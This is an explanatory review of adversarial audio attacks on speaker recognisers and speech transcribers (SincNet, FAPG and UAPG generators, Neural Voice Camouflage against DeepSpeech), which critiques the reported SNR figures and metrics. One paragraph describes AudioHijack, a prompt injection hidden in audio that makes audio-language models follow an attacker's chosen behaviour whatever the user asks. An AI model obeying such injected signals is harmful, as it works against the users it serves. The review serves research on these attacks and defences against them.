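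| Phoneme weight | Size weight | Sentences misidentified | SNR as printed | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | 1.52% | – | – |
| 0 | 0 | 99.7% | 18.56 dB | 1.09 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 96.5% | 56.39 dB | 3.72 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 86.7% | 57.79 dB | 3.61 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.2% | 57.20 dB | 4.20 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 93.9% | 58.00 dB | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 90.5% | 59.01 dB | 4.28 |

With neither penalty, the network nearly always fools SincNet but ruins the speech. Adding the size penalty restores most of the speech quality. Doubling that penalty makes the perturbation even smaller, but it slightly worsens the speech quality score (PESQ) and lowers the attack's success rate by about ten percentage points.

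Adding the phoneme term at weight 1 raised PESQ from 3.72 to 4.20 and the error rate from 96.5% to 99.2%, or about 37 more misidentified sentences. The higher error rate is surprising, because an extra penalty normally makes an attack less successful. The term may have steered training towards a better kind of perturbation, or one run may just have gone better than the other. It's hard to tell with only one result for each setting. Increasing the weight from 1 to 10 was a poor trade-off, because it raised PESQ by only 0.08 and lowered the error rate by almost nine percentage points.

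An error rate of 99.2% is also less impressive than it sounds. A system that guessed at random among 462 speakers would be wrong 99.8% of the time, so an untargeted attacker only has to destroy the information about the voice. According to the companion paper, random noise can do this too if it is loud enough. The result is interesting because the speech remained in good condition, a claim that rests on the SNR and PESQ figures.

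### Where the perturbation sits

The perturbation has energy at all frequencies but is clearly strongest from 7 to 8 kHz, the top of the range that audio sampled 16,000 times a second can represent. Li and colleagues left the reason open. In a journal version from October 2021, they added a second dataset, LibriSpeech, and found that high-frequency attacks worked better than low-frequency ones, the reverse of what earlier work on images had concluded. A likely explanation is that speech has little energy at these high frequencies, so a faint sound can greatly change the output of SincNet's highest filters.

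For PESQ, Li and colleagues cite ITU-T P.862, a standard for narrowband telephone speech, which ends at roughly 3.4 kHz. If they ran it in that form, the score of 4.20 barely reflects the strongest part of the perturbation. They call the perturbations imperceptible based on SNR and PESQ, without a listening test, but a young listener with headphones might well notice a faint hiss at 7 kHz.

It also suggests a simple defence, since a telephone line or a filter that cuts everything above 4 kHz would remove the strongest part of the perturbation. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues propose future work on speaker recognisers that concentrate on low frequencies.

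### Is it really 57.2 dB?

The paper gives this formula for SNR:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀[(σ_s² / σ_e²)]²

Here σ_s² is the mean square of the speech and σ_e² is the mean square of the perturbation. Their ratio is already a ratio of powers, so the formula's outer square doubles the decibel value. If Li and colleagues used the formula as printed, their 57.2 dB is 28.6 dB by the usual definition, and the perturbation's RMS amplitude is 3.7% of the speech's rather than 0.14%.

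The extra square could be a misprint. The companion paper's formula errs in the opposite direction, using the ratio of the two norms without squaring it, which halves the decibels. Taken literally, its best-sounding untargeted result of 49.87 dB would be 99.7 dB by the usual definition. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, such a perturbation is about thirty times smaller than the smallest step in a 16-bit recording. Yet the result's PESQ score was only 3.00, and the paper describes the noise as noticeable, so the reported figures can't have come from that formula. The printed formulas alone therefore don't establish how either paper calculated its decibels.

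The size penalty provides better evidence. If the 56.39 dB for the network trained without the phoneme term follows the usual definition, then for speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, as before, the perturbation has an RMS amplitude of 0.00015. A sample would have to be 66 times larger to exceed the margin of 0.01, so the penalty would hardly ever apply. Doubling its weight should then change almost nothing, but the error rate fell by ten points. If the true figure is half as high, 28.2 dB, the RMS amplitude is 0.0039, and samples beyond the margin would be fairly common. This argument assumes a typical speech level, and some of the ten points may be chance variation between training runs.

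The PESQ results support the same conclusion. One of the targeted attacks scored 3.16 at a printed 56.8 dB. A perturbation with 0.14% of the speech's amplitude seems unlikely to lower the score by more than a full point, especially if PESQ excluded most of the high frequencies, but one with 3.8% could easily do so.

So 28.6 dB is the more likely figure. The paper and the slides do not make clear which formula Li and colleagues used, but their released code would.

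An SNR of 57 dB is possible for an attack on a speaker recogniser. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) reports about 75 dB for Carlini and Wagner's per-example search. The network is faster than that search, but its perturbation is larger, and the correction changes by how much. Its amplitude is about 8 times that of the search if 57.2 dB is right and about 200 times if 28.6 dB is right, though the two attacks had different victim models.

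The difference in SNR formulas also affects the comparison with later networks. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-attention is What You Need to Fool a Speaker Recognition System*, attacked the same SincNet model on TIMIT with a larger network and reached an error rate of 99.83% at 36.71 dB, using the usual formula. This is about 8 dB better than the five-block network's 28.6 dB under that formula, though it looks much worse next to the 57.2 dB figure. Wang and colleagues compared their result with 44.13 dB for the universal perturbations and accepted that theirs was lower, without adjusting for the different formulas.

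#### A penalty on one side only

The size penalty has a problem of its own. Both the paper and the slides print it as

L_size = [max(s − s′ − m, 0)]²

where s is the original speech and s′ the perturbed speech. The term is positive only where the perturbation pushes a sample down by more than m. Pushing a sample up costs nothing, however far it goes.

An attacker network could exploit this by adding a constant positive offset to the whole recording. With a large enough offset, the useful part of the perturbation could vary widely without the total dropping below −m, and SincNet's band-pass filters would remove most of the offset. Such a perturbation would have a lot of energy near 0 Hz. The measured perturbations are instead strongest at high frequencies, and the size penalty did shrink them greatly, so either the code takes the absolute value of the difference, which the formula omits, or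 training did not exploit the gap. The reported results are believable either way, but anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper should penalise both directions.

### Other victims and chosen speakers

All of these figures are for the same copy of SincNet that the attacker network trained against. Li and colleagues left black-box attacks and transfer to other models for future work, and acknowledge that real attackers usually can't obtain the victim's gradients. There is reason to expect a large drop on other models, because the speaker loss stops at SincNet's decision boundary and another model's boundary may lie somewhere else.

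Targeted attacks are a harder test than untargeted ones, because noise has only a 0.2% chance of hitting one chosen speaker out of 462. Li and colleagues picked five target speakers at random. SincNet assigned an average of 72.1% of the perturbed sentences to the target, ranging from 57.6% to 91.4% across the five speakers. The average PESQ was 3.48, worse than the 4.20 of the untargeted attack. A rule that depends on 1.4 milliseconds of sound can therefore make SincNet assign most sentences, from hundreds of different voices, to one chosen speaker.

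It is unclear why some speakers are so much easier to imitate. The two best targets also had the lowest PESQ scores, 3.36 and 3.16, so the difference may partly be because the networks for those targets damaged the speech more.

The network does not take the target speaker as an input. The target is specified only in the loss, so each target requires a separately trained network. An attacker who wanted to imitate anyone in TIMIT would have to train 462 networks.

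## One generator for many targets, and the universal alternative, 2020–2021

Training a separate network for every target speaker is wasteful if the networks learn largely the same things. Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, trained one network that takes the target as an extra input. They call it the fast audio adversarial perturbation generator, or FAPG. (This is Yi Xie's group, not the one behind *Hearing the Unspoken*.)

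### A generator with interchangeable targets

FAPG is built on Wave-U-Net, a network designed to separate the sounds mixed in a recording. Five down-sampling blocks filter the waveform and lower its sampling rate, so that later filters cover a longer stretch of sound. Five up-sampling blocks then restore the original rate by interpolation. If each down-sampling block halves the rate, as in the original Wave-U-Net, a one-second clip of 16,000 samples is reduced to 500 time steps after the fifth block. The network can therefore respond to much longer patterns than Li and colleagues' five-block network, which processes 23 samples at a time.

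FAPG encodes each target in its own feature map, a block of trainable numbers added at the narrowest point of the network. Swapping the map changes the target while the rest of the network stays the same. Each map has to match the shape of the features it joins, which are smallest at this point, so the maps take up little memory.

A training step works like this:

1. Take 100 clips and pick one target at random.
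2. Insert that target's map and run the clips through the generator.
3. Clip each sample of the resulting perturbations to between −τ and τ, and add them to the clips.
4. Run the sums through the frozen victim and compute the loss.
5. Adjust the generator's weights and the chosen map, leaving the other maps alone.

The loss for one clip is

L = −log p_t + β · ‖δ‖₂

where p_t is the probability that the victim gives the target, δ is the perturbation and β is 0.1. The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the victim becomes surer of the target. The second penalises large perturbations.

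Li and colleagues had to drop the softmax because the gradient was nearly zero when the victim model was confident. FAPG keeps the softmax and trains without trouble because its attacks are always targeted. The target's probability, p_t, is close to 0 at the start of training, so the gradient is strong and fades only as the attack succeeds.

The limit τ starts at 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible sample. For speech, it falls to 0.05 after 3,000 of the 10,000 training steps and to 0.03 after 7,000. Xie, Li and colleagues report that training works better with this schedule but don't explain why. A likely reason is that clipping blocks the gradient for any sample beyond the limit, so a tight limit at the start would block it for much of the perturbation.

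One generator takes up about 2.4 MB. For a speaker recogniser with 109 speakers, separate generators would need 259 MB, while FAPG with 109 maps needs 3.53 MB. Each extra speaker adds about 0.01 MB. The attacker also trains one generator instead of 109.

Wave-U-Net suits speech partly because it accepts recordings of any length, but a map with a fixed shape fits only one length. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback, and all the clips in its experiments were cropped to a standard length for their task.

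### Against one step of a search, and against a full search

Of the three victims, one recognises ten spoken commands (89.2% accuracy on clean audio), one identifies the 109 speakers (92.8%), and one sorts city noises into ten classes (83.4%). The table gives the share of clips that each victim assigned to the chosen target, with the computing time per clip for the full searches and for FAPG. For each victim, all the attacks had the same limit on how much they could change any one sample.

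| Attack | Commands | Speakers | City noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.89% | 1.65% | 14.46% |
| PGD, within 0.065 s | 11.96% | 0.96% | 10.08% |
| Carlini–Wagner, within 0.065 s | 13.26% | 11.09% | 11.42% |
| PGD, full search | 96.03% (1.36 s) | 97.47% (4.33 s) | 91.74% (1.85 s) |
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 97.92% (9.16 s) | 98.08% (10.74 s) | 92.55% (4.69 s) |
| FAPG | 97.77% (0.05 s) | 98.35% (0.05 s) | 92.93% (0.05 s) |

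The large gap under the time limit is unsurprising, because 0.065 seconds is roughly the time that PGD or the Carlini–Wagner search needs for a single step. With ten classes, a random guess hits the target 10% of the time, so most of these results are close to chance. The comparison does show that an attacker with this little time can't just cut a search short.

The full searches are a fairer comparison. FAPG matches them to within two percentage points and is up to 214 times faster. That speedup excludes training, which takes a million single-clip passes through the victim model (10,000 steps of 100 clips). At 0.065 seconds a step, the Carlini–Wagner search on a speaker clip runs for about 165 steps. By that count, training FAPG takes as many passes as searching for perturbations for about 6,000 recordings.

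The searches are sometimes fast enough to keep up with the audio. PGD took 1.85 seconds for a 3.2-second city-noise clip, a real-time factor of 0.58. On the two speech tasks it was slower than real time, with factors of about 1.4 and 2.5.

Xie, Li and colleagues measure the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak, and the ratio is about −30 dB for speech and −18 dB for the city noises. These figures are not SNRs. If speech peaks at 1 and has an RMS amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation that stays at its limit of 0.03 throughout gives an SNR of only about 10 dB. The actual SNR is probably higher, since few perturbations stay at the limit throughout, but the paper reports neither an SNR nor a listening test. FAPG's success rates therefore can't be compared directly with those of Li and colleagues' network, which probably worked at about 28.6 dB on a different victim.

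Xie, Li and colleagues imagine an attacker who gets a brief chance to record someone and alter their speech on the spot. FAPG cuts the computing time to 0.05 seconds, but it is not causal, because it needs the whole clip before it can generate a perturbation, which then fits only that clip. Software between a microphone and a recogniser would have to hold back a one-second command for 1.05 seconds. In a room, the command would be over before a loudspeaker could play the perturbation.

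### Training the input instead of the network

The same paper gets around this by using the generator to produce universal perturbations. Poursaeed and colleagues had done this for images by training a network whose input was a fixed random pattern. The universal generator, UAPG, trains only the input instead. It freezes the weights and maps of a trained FAPG and replaces the speech with a vector U, which is as long as a clip and starts out random.

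At each step, the attacker picks a random target, runs U through the generator with that target's map, and adds the resulting perturbation to 100 clips. The attacker then updates U using the average loss over the clips. After 8,000 steps, combining U with 109 maps gives 109 universal perturbations, one for each speaker. The attacker can compute them in advance, store them and discard the generator.

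With white-box access, universal perturbations made the victim models classify 89.90% of commands, 89.59% of speaker clips and 86.05% of city noises as the target, seven to nine points below FAPG at the same size limit. Xie, Li and colleagues also plotted the speech-command perturbations along their two main directions of variation. FAPG's perturbations for a given target command formed a cluster, and the universal perturbation for that command lay inside it. A two-dimensional plot can miss other differences, but this one suggests that much of what FAPG adds to a clip depends on the target rather than on the speech.

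The paper's introduction reports that UAPG gains 37 points over another universal perturbation method, but that method was designed to cause any error rather than a chosen one. UAPG's gain over targeted methods is small. On city noises it beat the optimisation method that Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) describe in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* by 0.65 points. On speakers it beat the same group's earlier direct search, which Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, by 3.4 points (89.59% against 86.17%). Even that gap may be overstated, because *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists 90.19% for the earlier search, though the test conditions may have differed. A generator does not seem to find much better universal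 perturbations than a direct search, and its main benefit is that one training run covers every target.

For the black-box test, Xie, Li and colleagues trained UAPG on a surrogate model for each task and tested the perturbations on the usual victim models. The victim models misclassified 73.48% of commands, 80.50% of speaker clips and 69.26% of city noises. These fooling rates count every error, including the 7% to 17% of clips that the models misclassify without any perturbation. The paper doesn't give the share of clips classified as the chosen target. It compares the 73.48% with the 43.5% that Gong and colleagues reached on live commands, but their figure counts only changed predictions, so part of the gap comes from the difference in definition.

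The paper tests transfer only for the universal version, so it doesn't show whether FAPG's input-specific perturbations, which fit their victim model more closely, would also transfer.

### Universal perturbations from random numbers

At almost the same time, Li and colleagues built a generator of universal perturbations for SincNet, the speaker recogniser that their five-block network also attacks. The generator uses a series of up-sampling blocks to expand 100 random numbers into 3,200 samples, or 200 milliseconds of sound. The attacker repeats this sound until it covers the recording and cuts off the excess.

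Both networks attack the same copy of SincNet on the same TIMIT sentences, so their results allow a rough comparison between a perturbation that responds to the speech and one that doesn't. PESQ is the safer measure of quality because their published SNRs use different formulas. In untargeted attacks, the universal perturbations degraded the speech much more for a similar error rate. They caused errors on 97.0% of sentences with a PESQ of 3.00, while the five-block network caused errors on 99.2% with a PESQ of 4.20.

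Targeted attacks are harder to judge because the universal perturbations succeeded more often but were more intrusive. They made the system attribute 97.2% of sentences to the chosen speaker, compared with 72.1% for the five-block network, but their average PESQ was 2.48, compared with 3.48. On LibriSpeech, which has 2,484 speakers, their average success rate fell to 64.1%, ranging from 40.8% to 95.5% across five targets, and their PESQ fell to 2.11. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of speakers.

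They also tried perturbations of 400 and 600 milliseconds. When the perturbations were very quiet, the shorter ones did better, and the longest did worse than random noise. Longer ones should do at least as well, because a 600-millisecond perturbation could consist of the 200-millisecond one played three times. But the networks had all trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the ones for longer perturbations had probably not finished training.

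A universal perturbation is a fixed sound, and Li and colleagues point out that a search yields only one per run, whereas their network can generate a new one from every draw of random numbers. Variety matters because a listener who has captured one perturbation can remove only that one. As evidence, they mixed two draws in different proportions, and every mixture worked, with error rates between 94.5% and 98.3%. But a generator that ignored its input and always produced nearly the same sound would also pass this test, and the paper doesn't measure how much the perturbations differ.

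### What hearing the speech is worth

In principle, an attacker who hears more can always do at least as well. Write L(x, δ) for the victim's loss on speech x with perturbation δ, E for an average, and h for the part of the speech heard so far. Then, at the same size limit,

max_δ E[L(x, δ)] ≤ E_h[ max_δ E[L(x, δ) | h] ] ≤ E_x[ max_δ L(x, δ) ]

The left side is the best universal perturbation, chosen once for all speech. The middle is the best perturbation an attacker of live speech can choose after hearing h, when it must allow for everything that might follow. The right side is the best perturbation for each complete recording. Each step to the right never weakens the attack, because an attacker can ignore what it has heard.

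The inequality applies to the best possible perturbations, and trained networks can fall short of them, as Poursaeed and colleagues' did on one image classifier. If UAPG and FAPG were both close to their best, though, a live attacker could gain only part of the seven-to-nine-point gap between them by listening. The gap might be wider for quieter perturbations or for full sentences. It might also be narrower if the universal perturbation came from a search over all possible ones, because UAPG could adjust only U.

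In exchange for this modest loss, a universal perturbation needs no computing at the time of use beyond what Lan and colleagues call one addition. In *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020) ran one on a small microcontroller attached to a microphone, to protect internet calls from a system that transcribes them and searches the transcripts for topics. The perturbation lasts three seconds and repeats throughout the call. To make sure it would still work when repeated, they trained it on nine-second pieces of speech with three copies laid end to end.

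With the perturbation at an SNR of 16.7 dB, the topic detector recovered 10% of the topics it had found in the clean speech, compared with 36% to 38% under random noise of about the same size. After Skype compressed the call, it recovered 20.3% with the perturbation and 31.5% to 42.1% with the noise, so the perturbation lost a good part of its advantage. Multiplying the stored perturbation by a constant to make it louder or quieter worked about as well as training one for that loudness.

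The approach extends to targeted attacks on transcription. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) describes fixed sounds that make a recogniser output a chosen phrase, such as "thank you", whatever the person says. The attack works only for some phrases.

A fixed perturbation that ignores the speech also can't stay synchronized with it. The UAPG perturbation is as long as a clip and starts when the clip starts, but an attacker can't arrange that timing when playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. Lan and colleagues describe a later attack, AdvPulse, that avoids this problem by training a short universal perturbation to work at any point in the speech. Its success rate was 96.9%, but its SNR was only 8.3 dB.

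The most serious objection to a universal perturbation is that a listener who knows it can subtract it. In software the subtraction is exact, since (x + δ) − δ = x. Chiquier and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer perturbations that depend on the speech, but they don't test the subtraction. Mathov and colleagues found that ordinary noise cancellation, based on a short stretch of the call in which nobody speaks, removed most of the effect, so an eavesdropper need not know the perturbation in advance. They suggest playing the perturbation only during speech and giving each device a different one.

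Playing a universal perturbation only during speech slows its removal but doesn't prevent it, because an eavesdropper can still estimate the repeated sound by averaging. Averaging N aligned repeats leaves the perturbation unchanged but cuts the energy of the speech to about 1/N of its original level. At an SNR of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the perturbation's energy. Averaging 1,000 repeats reduces that to a tenth of the perturbation's energy, so subtracting the average would remove about 90% of it. Those repeats take 200 seconds of speech for a 200-millisecond perturbation and 50 minutes for a three-second one. Removal would take longer on real calls, because these figures assume perfect alignment and no compression.

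Perturbations that depend on the speech are also vulnerable to removal. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that a remover with partial knowledge of a feed-forward generator could considerably reduce its perturbations. *VSMask* (2023), a system that protects live speech from voice cloning, uses both kinds of perturbation. It covers the opening words with a universal one because its predictor has not yet received any speech.

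### Universal over what?

In *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained each universal perturbation on 15 recordings of a single speaker. Each was specific to that speaker but worked on other sentences they spoke, with success rates of 96% to 99% at SNRs of 22 to 24 dB when added in software. Having to cover only one voice may have helped to keep the perturbation quiet.

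In May 2026, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Chen, Wang and colleagues applied a related idea to audio-language models, which take in sound and text and reply to spoken or written requests. Their method, AudioHijack, described in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, alters a recording so that a model given it does what the attacker chose, whatever the user asks about it. Across 13 models, average success on requests not used in training was 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The signal doesn't depend on the user's request because the optimisation averages over many sample requests, much as UAPG averages over clips. Each signal is computed for one recording, so it isn't universal in the strict sense, and the computation takes thousands of gradient steps and uses no attacker network. The method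 also needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, and Chen and colleagues found that its signals transferred poorly between model families.

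## Predicting the perturbation for speech not yet heard, 2021–2022

Chiquier and colleagues wanted a perturbation that adapts to live speech. Universal perturbations can play over live speech but are the same whatever is said, and FAPG needs all of the speech before it can generate a perturbation. The attacker network from Chiquier's team, Neural Voice Camouflage, takes the last two seconds of a conversation as input and produces half a second of sound to play over the words that come next. The team meant it for people who want to talk in a room without a nearby device transcribing them. Gong and colleagues had already disturbed live speech, but their victim model only chose among ten words. The main victim model here is DeepSpeech, which transcribes whole sentences.

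### Why a perturbation goes stale

At 16,000 samples a second, a new sample arrives every 63 microseconds. To perturb a sound as it occurs, a system would have to record the sound, compute a perturbation and play it within that time. Real systems are far slower, so the perturbation they compute overlaps with later speech.

This delay matters for PGD, though it wouldn't for a fixed noise, because PGD fits its perturbation to one recording. It adds energy at the moments and frequencies where a small change pushes DeepSpeech away from the letters of the words in that recording. Half a second later, the speaker may be a word or two further on, and the added energy falls on a different vowel or on a pause. The word error rate under PGD therefore fell from 100.9% to 20.5% when the perturbations played late.

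### Forecasting the perturbation instead of the speech

One approach is to predict the coming speech and run PGD on the prediction. Joe and colleagues used this approach successfully on medical records and motion-sensor readings, but Chiquier and colleagues considered it infeasible for speech because a sentence can continue in many ways and half a second of audio contains 8,000 samples. They instead trained their network to predict the perturbation directly.

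The two approaches can choose different perturbations even with the best possible forecast of the speech. Suppose someone has said "I'd like a cup of", and the next word is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee". One perturbation disrupts "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10% of the time, and another disrupts each of them 60% of the time. An attacker who guesses "tea" and optimises for it picks the first, which works 50% of the time overall, while the second would work 60% of the time.

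In the earlier notation for live attackers, the network is trained to output the perturbation δ that maximises E[L(x, δ) | h], the victim's average loss over everything that might follow the speech heard so far, h. Training doesn't require a list of possible continuations, because similar openings continue differently across many recordings and the network learns an output that works well across them.

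Gong and colleagues' network also had to allow for different ways the speech might continue, but it did so by averaging the expert's outputs, and the average of two effective burst times can be ineffective. Chiquier and colleagues' network trains on the victim model's loss, so it isn't rewarded for a compromise that fails to fool the victim.

### The objective and one cycle

With d for the delay and r for the duration of each piece of perturbation, the training objective is

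maximise the average of L(f(x_t + g_θ(x_{t−r−d})), y_t) over θ, subject to ‖g_θ(x_{t−r−d})‖ ≤ ε

Here x_t is the speech up to time t, y_t is its correct transcript, f is DeepSpeech with its weights frozen, and L is the CTC loss. The subscript t − r − d expresses the causal constraint. A piece of perturbation that ends at time t starts at t − r, and the network must compute it from speech that ends d seconds before the piece starts. Both r and d are 0.5 seconds in the main experiments.

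The first cycle runs like this:

1. From 0 to 2 seconds, the microphone records and no perturbation plays.
2. At 2 seconds, the network processes the recording, which takes 0.014 seconds.
3. The system waits until 2.5 seconds. The delay leaves room for slow recording and playback as well as the computation.
4. From 2.5 to 3 seconds, the loudspeaker plays the perturbation.

Meanwhile, at 2.5 seconds, the network processes the speech from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and computes the piece for 3 to 3.5 seconds. From then on the pieces follow each other without gaps. While a piece plays, the latest speech used to compute it is between half a second and one second old.

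The computation takes up only about 3% of each half-second cycle. Chiquier and colleagues also give a rougher figure of 50 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, or 10% of the cycle. They tried delays of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 second, and the shortest worked best, so a system with faster audio equipment could probably do better with a shorter delay. It could also run the network more often and play shorter pieces, so that each piece was based on more recent audio.

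The first 2.5 seconds remain unprotected. In *VoiceBlock*, O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues criticise this idle period and present their own live system, which filters a speaker's outgoing audio in software with a delay of milliseconds. *VSMask* later adopted the predictive network and covered the gap with a universal perturbation. In a long conversation, the gap occurs only once if the microphone stays on. After a pause, though, the two-second window contains mostly silence, which reveals little about the next sentence.

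### The network and its training

The network takes in a short-time Fourier transform of the two seconds of speech, which measures the frequencies in 20-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds. The transform has two numbers for each of 161 frequencies in each of 204 frames, or about 65,700 numbers in total. Eight of the network's 13 layers condense this input by down-sampling, four expand the result by up-sampling, and the last, a linear layer, outputs a waveform of 8,000 samples.

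Chiquier and colleagues also tried a network that outputs a Fourier transform, but not every array of numbers it could output corresponds to a sound that a loudspeaker can play. Predicting the waveform directly was simpler and worked better.

The last step limits the perturbation's size by passing each sample through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by ε. The limit ε is 0.008 times the peak of the speech. Unlike FAPG's hard clipping, tanh flattens gradually, so some gradient still gets through near the limit.

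Speech datasets usually include a transcript of each recording but not the timing of each word. Without knowing which words fall in a given half-second, training can't compute DeepSpeech's loss on that piece alone, so it has to perturb the whole recording first. For a ten-second recording, the network runs 15 times to cover the audio from 2.5 seconds to the end. DeepSpeech then transcribes the perturbed recording, and the gradient of its loss flows back through all 15 pieces to the single set of weights that produced them. This also rewards the network when a piece disrupts the transcription of neighbouring words.

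Training used 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. Four passes through the data took about two days on eight graphics cards. O'Reilly and colleagues count this as roughly 16 GPU-days and object to the size of the model, but training is needed only once for each victim.

### Results on DeepSpeech

The table gives DeepSpeech's word error rates on unaltered speech and on speech with each of three additions. The white noise is set at 0.1 of the speech peak, which is 12.5 times the amplitude limit for the other attacks.

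| | DeepSpeech | With language model | With denoiser | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.3% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 18.7% |
| White noise at 0.008 | 12.8% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 19.4% |
| White noise at 0.1 | 47.1% | 30.7% | 12.2% | 19.3% |
| PGD, applied late | 20.5% | 17.2% | 27.7% | 22.5% |
| Attacker network | 80.2% | 87.6% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| PGD, whole recording | 100.9% | 100.5% | 28.0% | 82.8% |

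On undefended DeepSpeech, the network's error rate is 3.9 times that of late PGD, the ratio Chiquier and colleagues give in their abstract. This ratio understates the difference because both figures include DeepSpeech's 11.3% error rate without an attack. The network adds 68.9 percentage points and late PGD adds 9.2, a ratio of 7.5.

The network adds 77% as many errors as PGD with the whole recording, and part of the shortfall must come from the opening seconds, when the network adds no perturbation. If the words in a ten-second recording are evenly spread and DeepSpeech transcribes the first 2.5 seconds as well as it does clean speech, an overall error rate of 80.2% requires a rate of 103% over the remaining 7.5 seconds, about the same as PGD achieves. By this rough estimate, lacking the upcoming speech weakens the attack only slightly compared with ten steps of PGD, though a longer search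 might find stronger perturbations.

The error rate counts extra words as errors, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that DeepSpeech missed 80% of the words. If someone says ten words and the transcript has six of them right, four wrong and four extra, the error rate is 80%. Extra words are common in the published transcripts. Evarts (2022), in *Concerned Your Smartphone Is Spying on You?*, a Columbia University press release, quotes Vondrick as saying that the algorithm blocks a microphone from correctly hearing your words 80% of the time. The measurement doesn't support that wording.

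The results with a language model show the same problem with word error rate. The language model steers DeepSpeech towards real words and plausible sentences, which removes some errors on clean speech. Under attack, adding it raised the word error rate from 80.2% to 87.6%. Chiquier and colleagues found in the transcripts that it was splitting invented words into two real ones, which adds to the error count. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, fell slightly, from 51.4% to 49.0%, so the language model probably didn't make the speech harder to recover.

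These results are for the model that the network trained against. On wav2vec 2.0, the same network raised the error rate from 3.8% to only 28.0%, and a 2026 re-implementation by Xie and colleagues reached at most 12.2%.

### How much does it depend on the speech?

Attacker networks for images sometimes produced nearly the same pattern whatever the input. To check whether their speech network did the same, Chiquier and colleagues swapped perturbations between recordings of different speakers, repeating those that were too short and cutting those that were too long. The word error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, so most of the effect depends on matching the perturbation to the speech.

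Even at 35.0%, a perturbation made for somebody else's sentence still caused more errors than late PGD did with the right speaker's own speech, and nearly three times as many as white noise at the same limit. About a third of the errors that the network adds remain after the swap, and these seem to come from a general pattern that disturbs DeepSpeech whatever a person says.

The transcripts also suggest such a pattern. The word "with" repeatedly appears where nobody said it, often next to "lights", "lighted" or "flighted". On a spectrogram, which plots frequencies over time, the perturbations resemble formants, the bands of energy that distinguish vowels. DeepSpeech may be transcribing the perturbation as if it were a faint second voice.

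The swap can't cleanly separate the two parts because it changes the speaker and the words together. The network could be responding more to the voice than to what the person is about to say. The swap may also weaken the perturbation for incidental reasons. For example, if a short perturbation includes its silent opening, repeating it leaves another 2.5 seconds of speech uncovered.

A universal perturbation trained on DeepSpeech with the same limit would have been a better test of how many errors the prediction adds. It could have been much stronger than the swapped perturbations, since the network was never trained to produce sounds that work on other people's sentences. Chiquier and colleagues left universal perturbations out of the comparison because a listener can subtract them. That is a reason to prefer another method, but it doesn't show how much the prediction contributes.

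Their experiment with delay gives some further evidence. The error rate fell as the delay grew from zero to one second. A longer delay also leaves more of the opening uncovered, but the error rate fell further than they calculated it would for that reason alone. Timing therefore matters in itself, although they describe the decline as mild.

The meaning of the decline depends on the procedure, which the main text and the appendix describe differently. In the main text, the network was trained for zero delay and its perturbations were then played late, which tests how well they tolerate bad timing. According to the appendix, the network was retrained for each delay, which would test how much harder it is to predict further ahead. Under either procedure, a perturbation unrelated to the coming speech would not lose effectiveness like this.

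### Denoising and adversarial training

An eavesdropper may try to clean the recording before transcribing it. To test this, Chiquier and colleagues put a denoising network in front of DeepSpeech. The denoiser removed white noise almost completely, even at 0.1 of the speech peak. They then retrained the attacker network with the denoiser in place, passing the gradient back through both the recogniser and the denoiser. With the retrained attacker, DeepSpeech's word error rate was 47.0%, compared with 12.1% for clean speech.

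This is higher than the 28.0% for PGD with the whole recording. An attacker who knows the whole sentence can always do at least as well as one who doesn't, so PGD must have stopped far short of the best perturbation, although it ran for 30 steps here instead of 10. Late PGD reached 27.7%, so PGD's small success with the denoiser in place hardly depended on matching the speech. Training on 100 hours of recordings evidently produced a way past the denoiser that PGD's short search on one recording missed.

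The second defence was adversarial training, which trains the recogniser on perturbed speech. Half of each training batch was clean, and half carried perturbations from three steps of PGD. DeepSpeech became more resistant, but its error rate on clean speech rose from 11.3% to 18.7%. The attacker network reached 52.5% against the adversarially trained model.

The paper is inconsistent about whether Chiquier and colleagues retrained the attacker network to get that figure. When describing the defences, they write that they retrained it against the hardened DeepSpeech, and they give the retrained network its own symbol. But when discussing the results, they write that the attack works "even without retraining".

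The first account is more likely to be right. The same passage of the discussion has adversarial training cutting the attack's word error rate by 20.7 points and its character error rate by 31.6, but the table gives reductions of 27.7 and 22.4. The passage therefore seems to describe older results. The project page still gives an advantage of 4.17 times over the baselines, where the final paper has 3.9, so the results certainly changed at some point. The remark about not retraining is probably out of date too. If it isn't, a retrained network would presumably have done better than 52.5%.

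Neither defence was a very hard test of the attack. PGD with access to the whole recording still gave the hardened DeepSpeech an error rate of 82.8%, though Chiquier and colleagues call the model very robust. It was also trained on PGD perturbations and not on the attacker network's, although an eavesdropper with a copy of that network could train on them.

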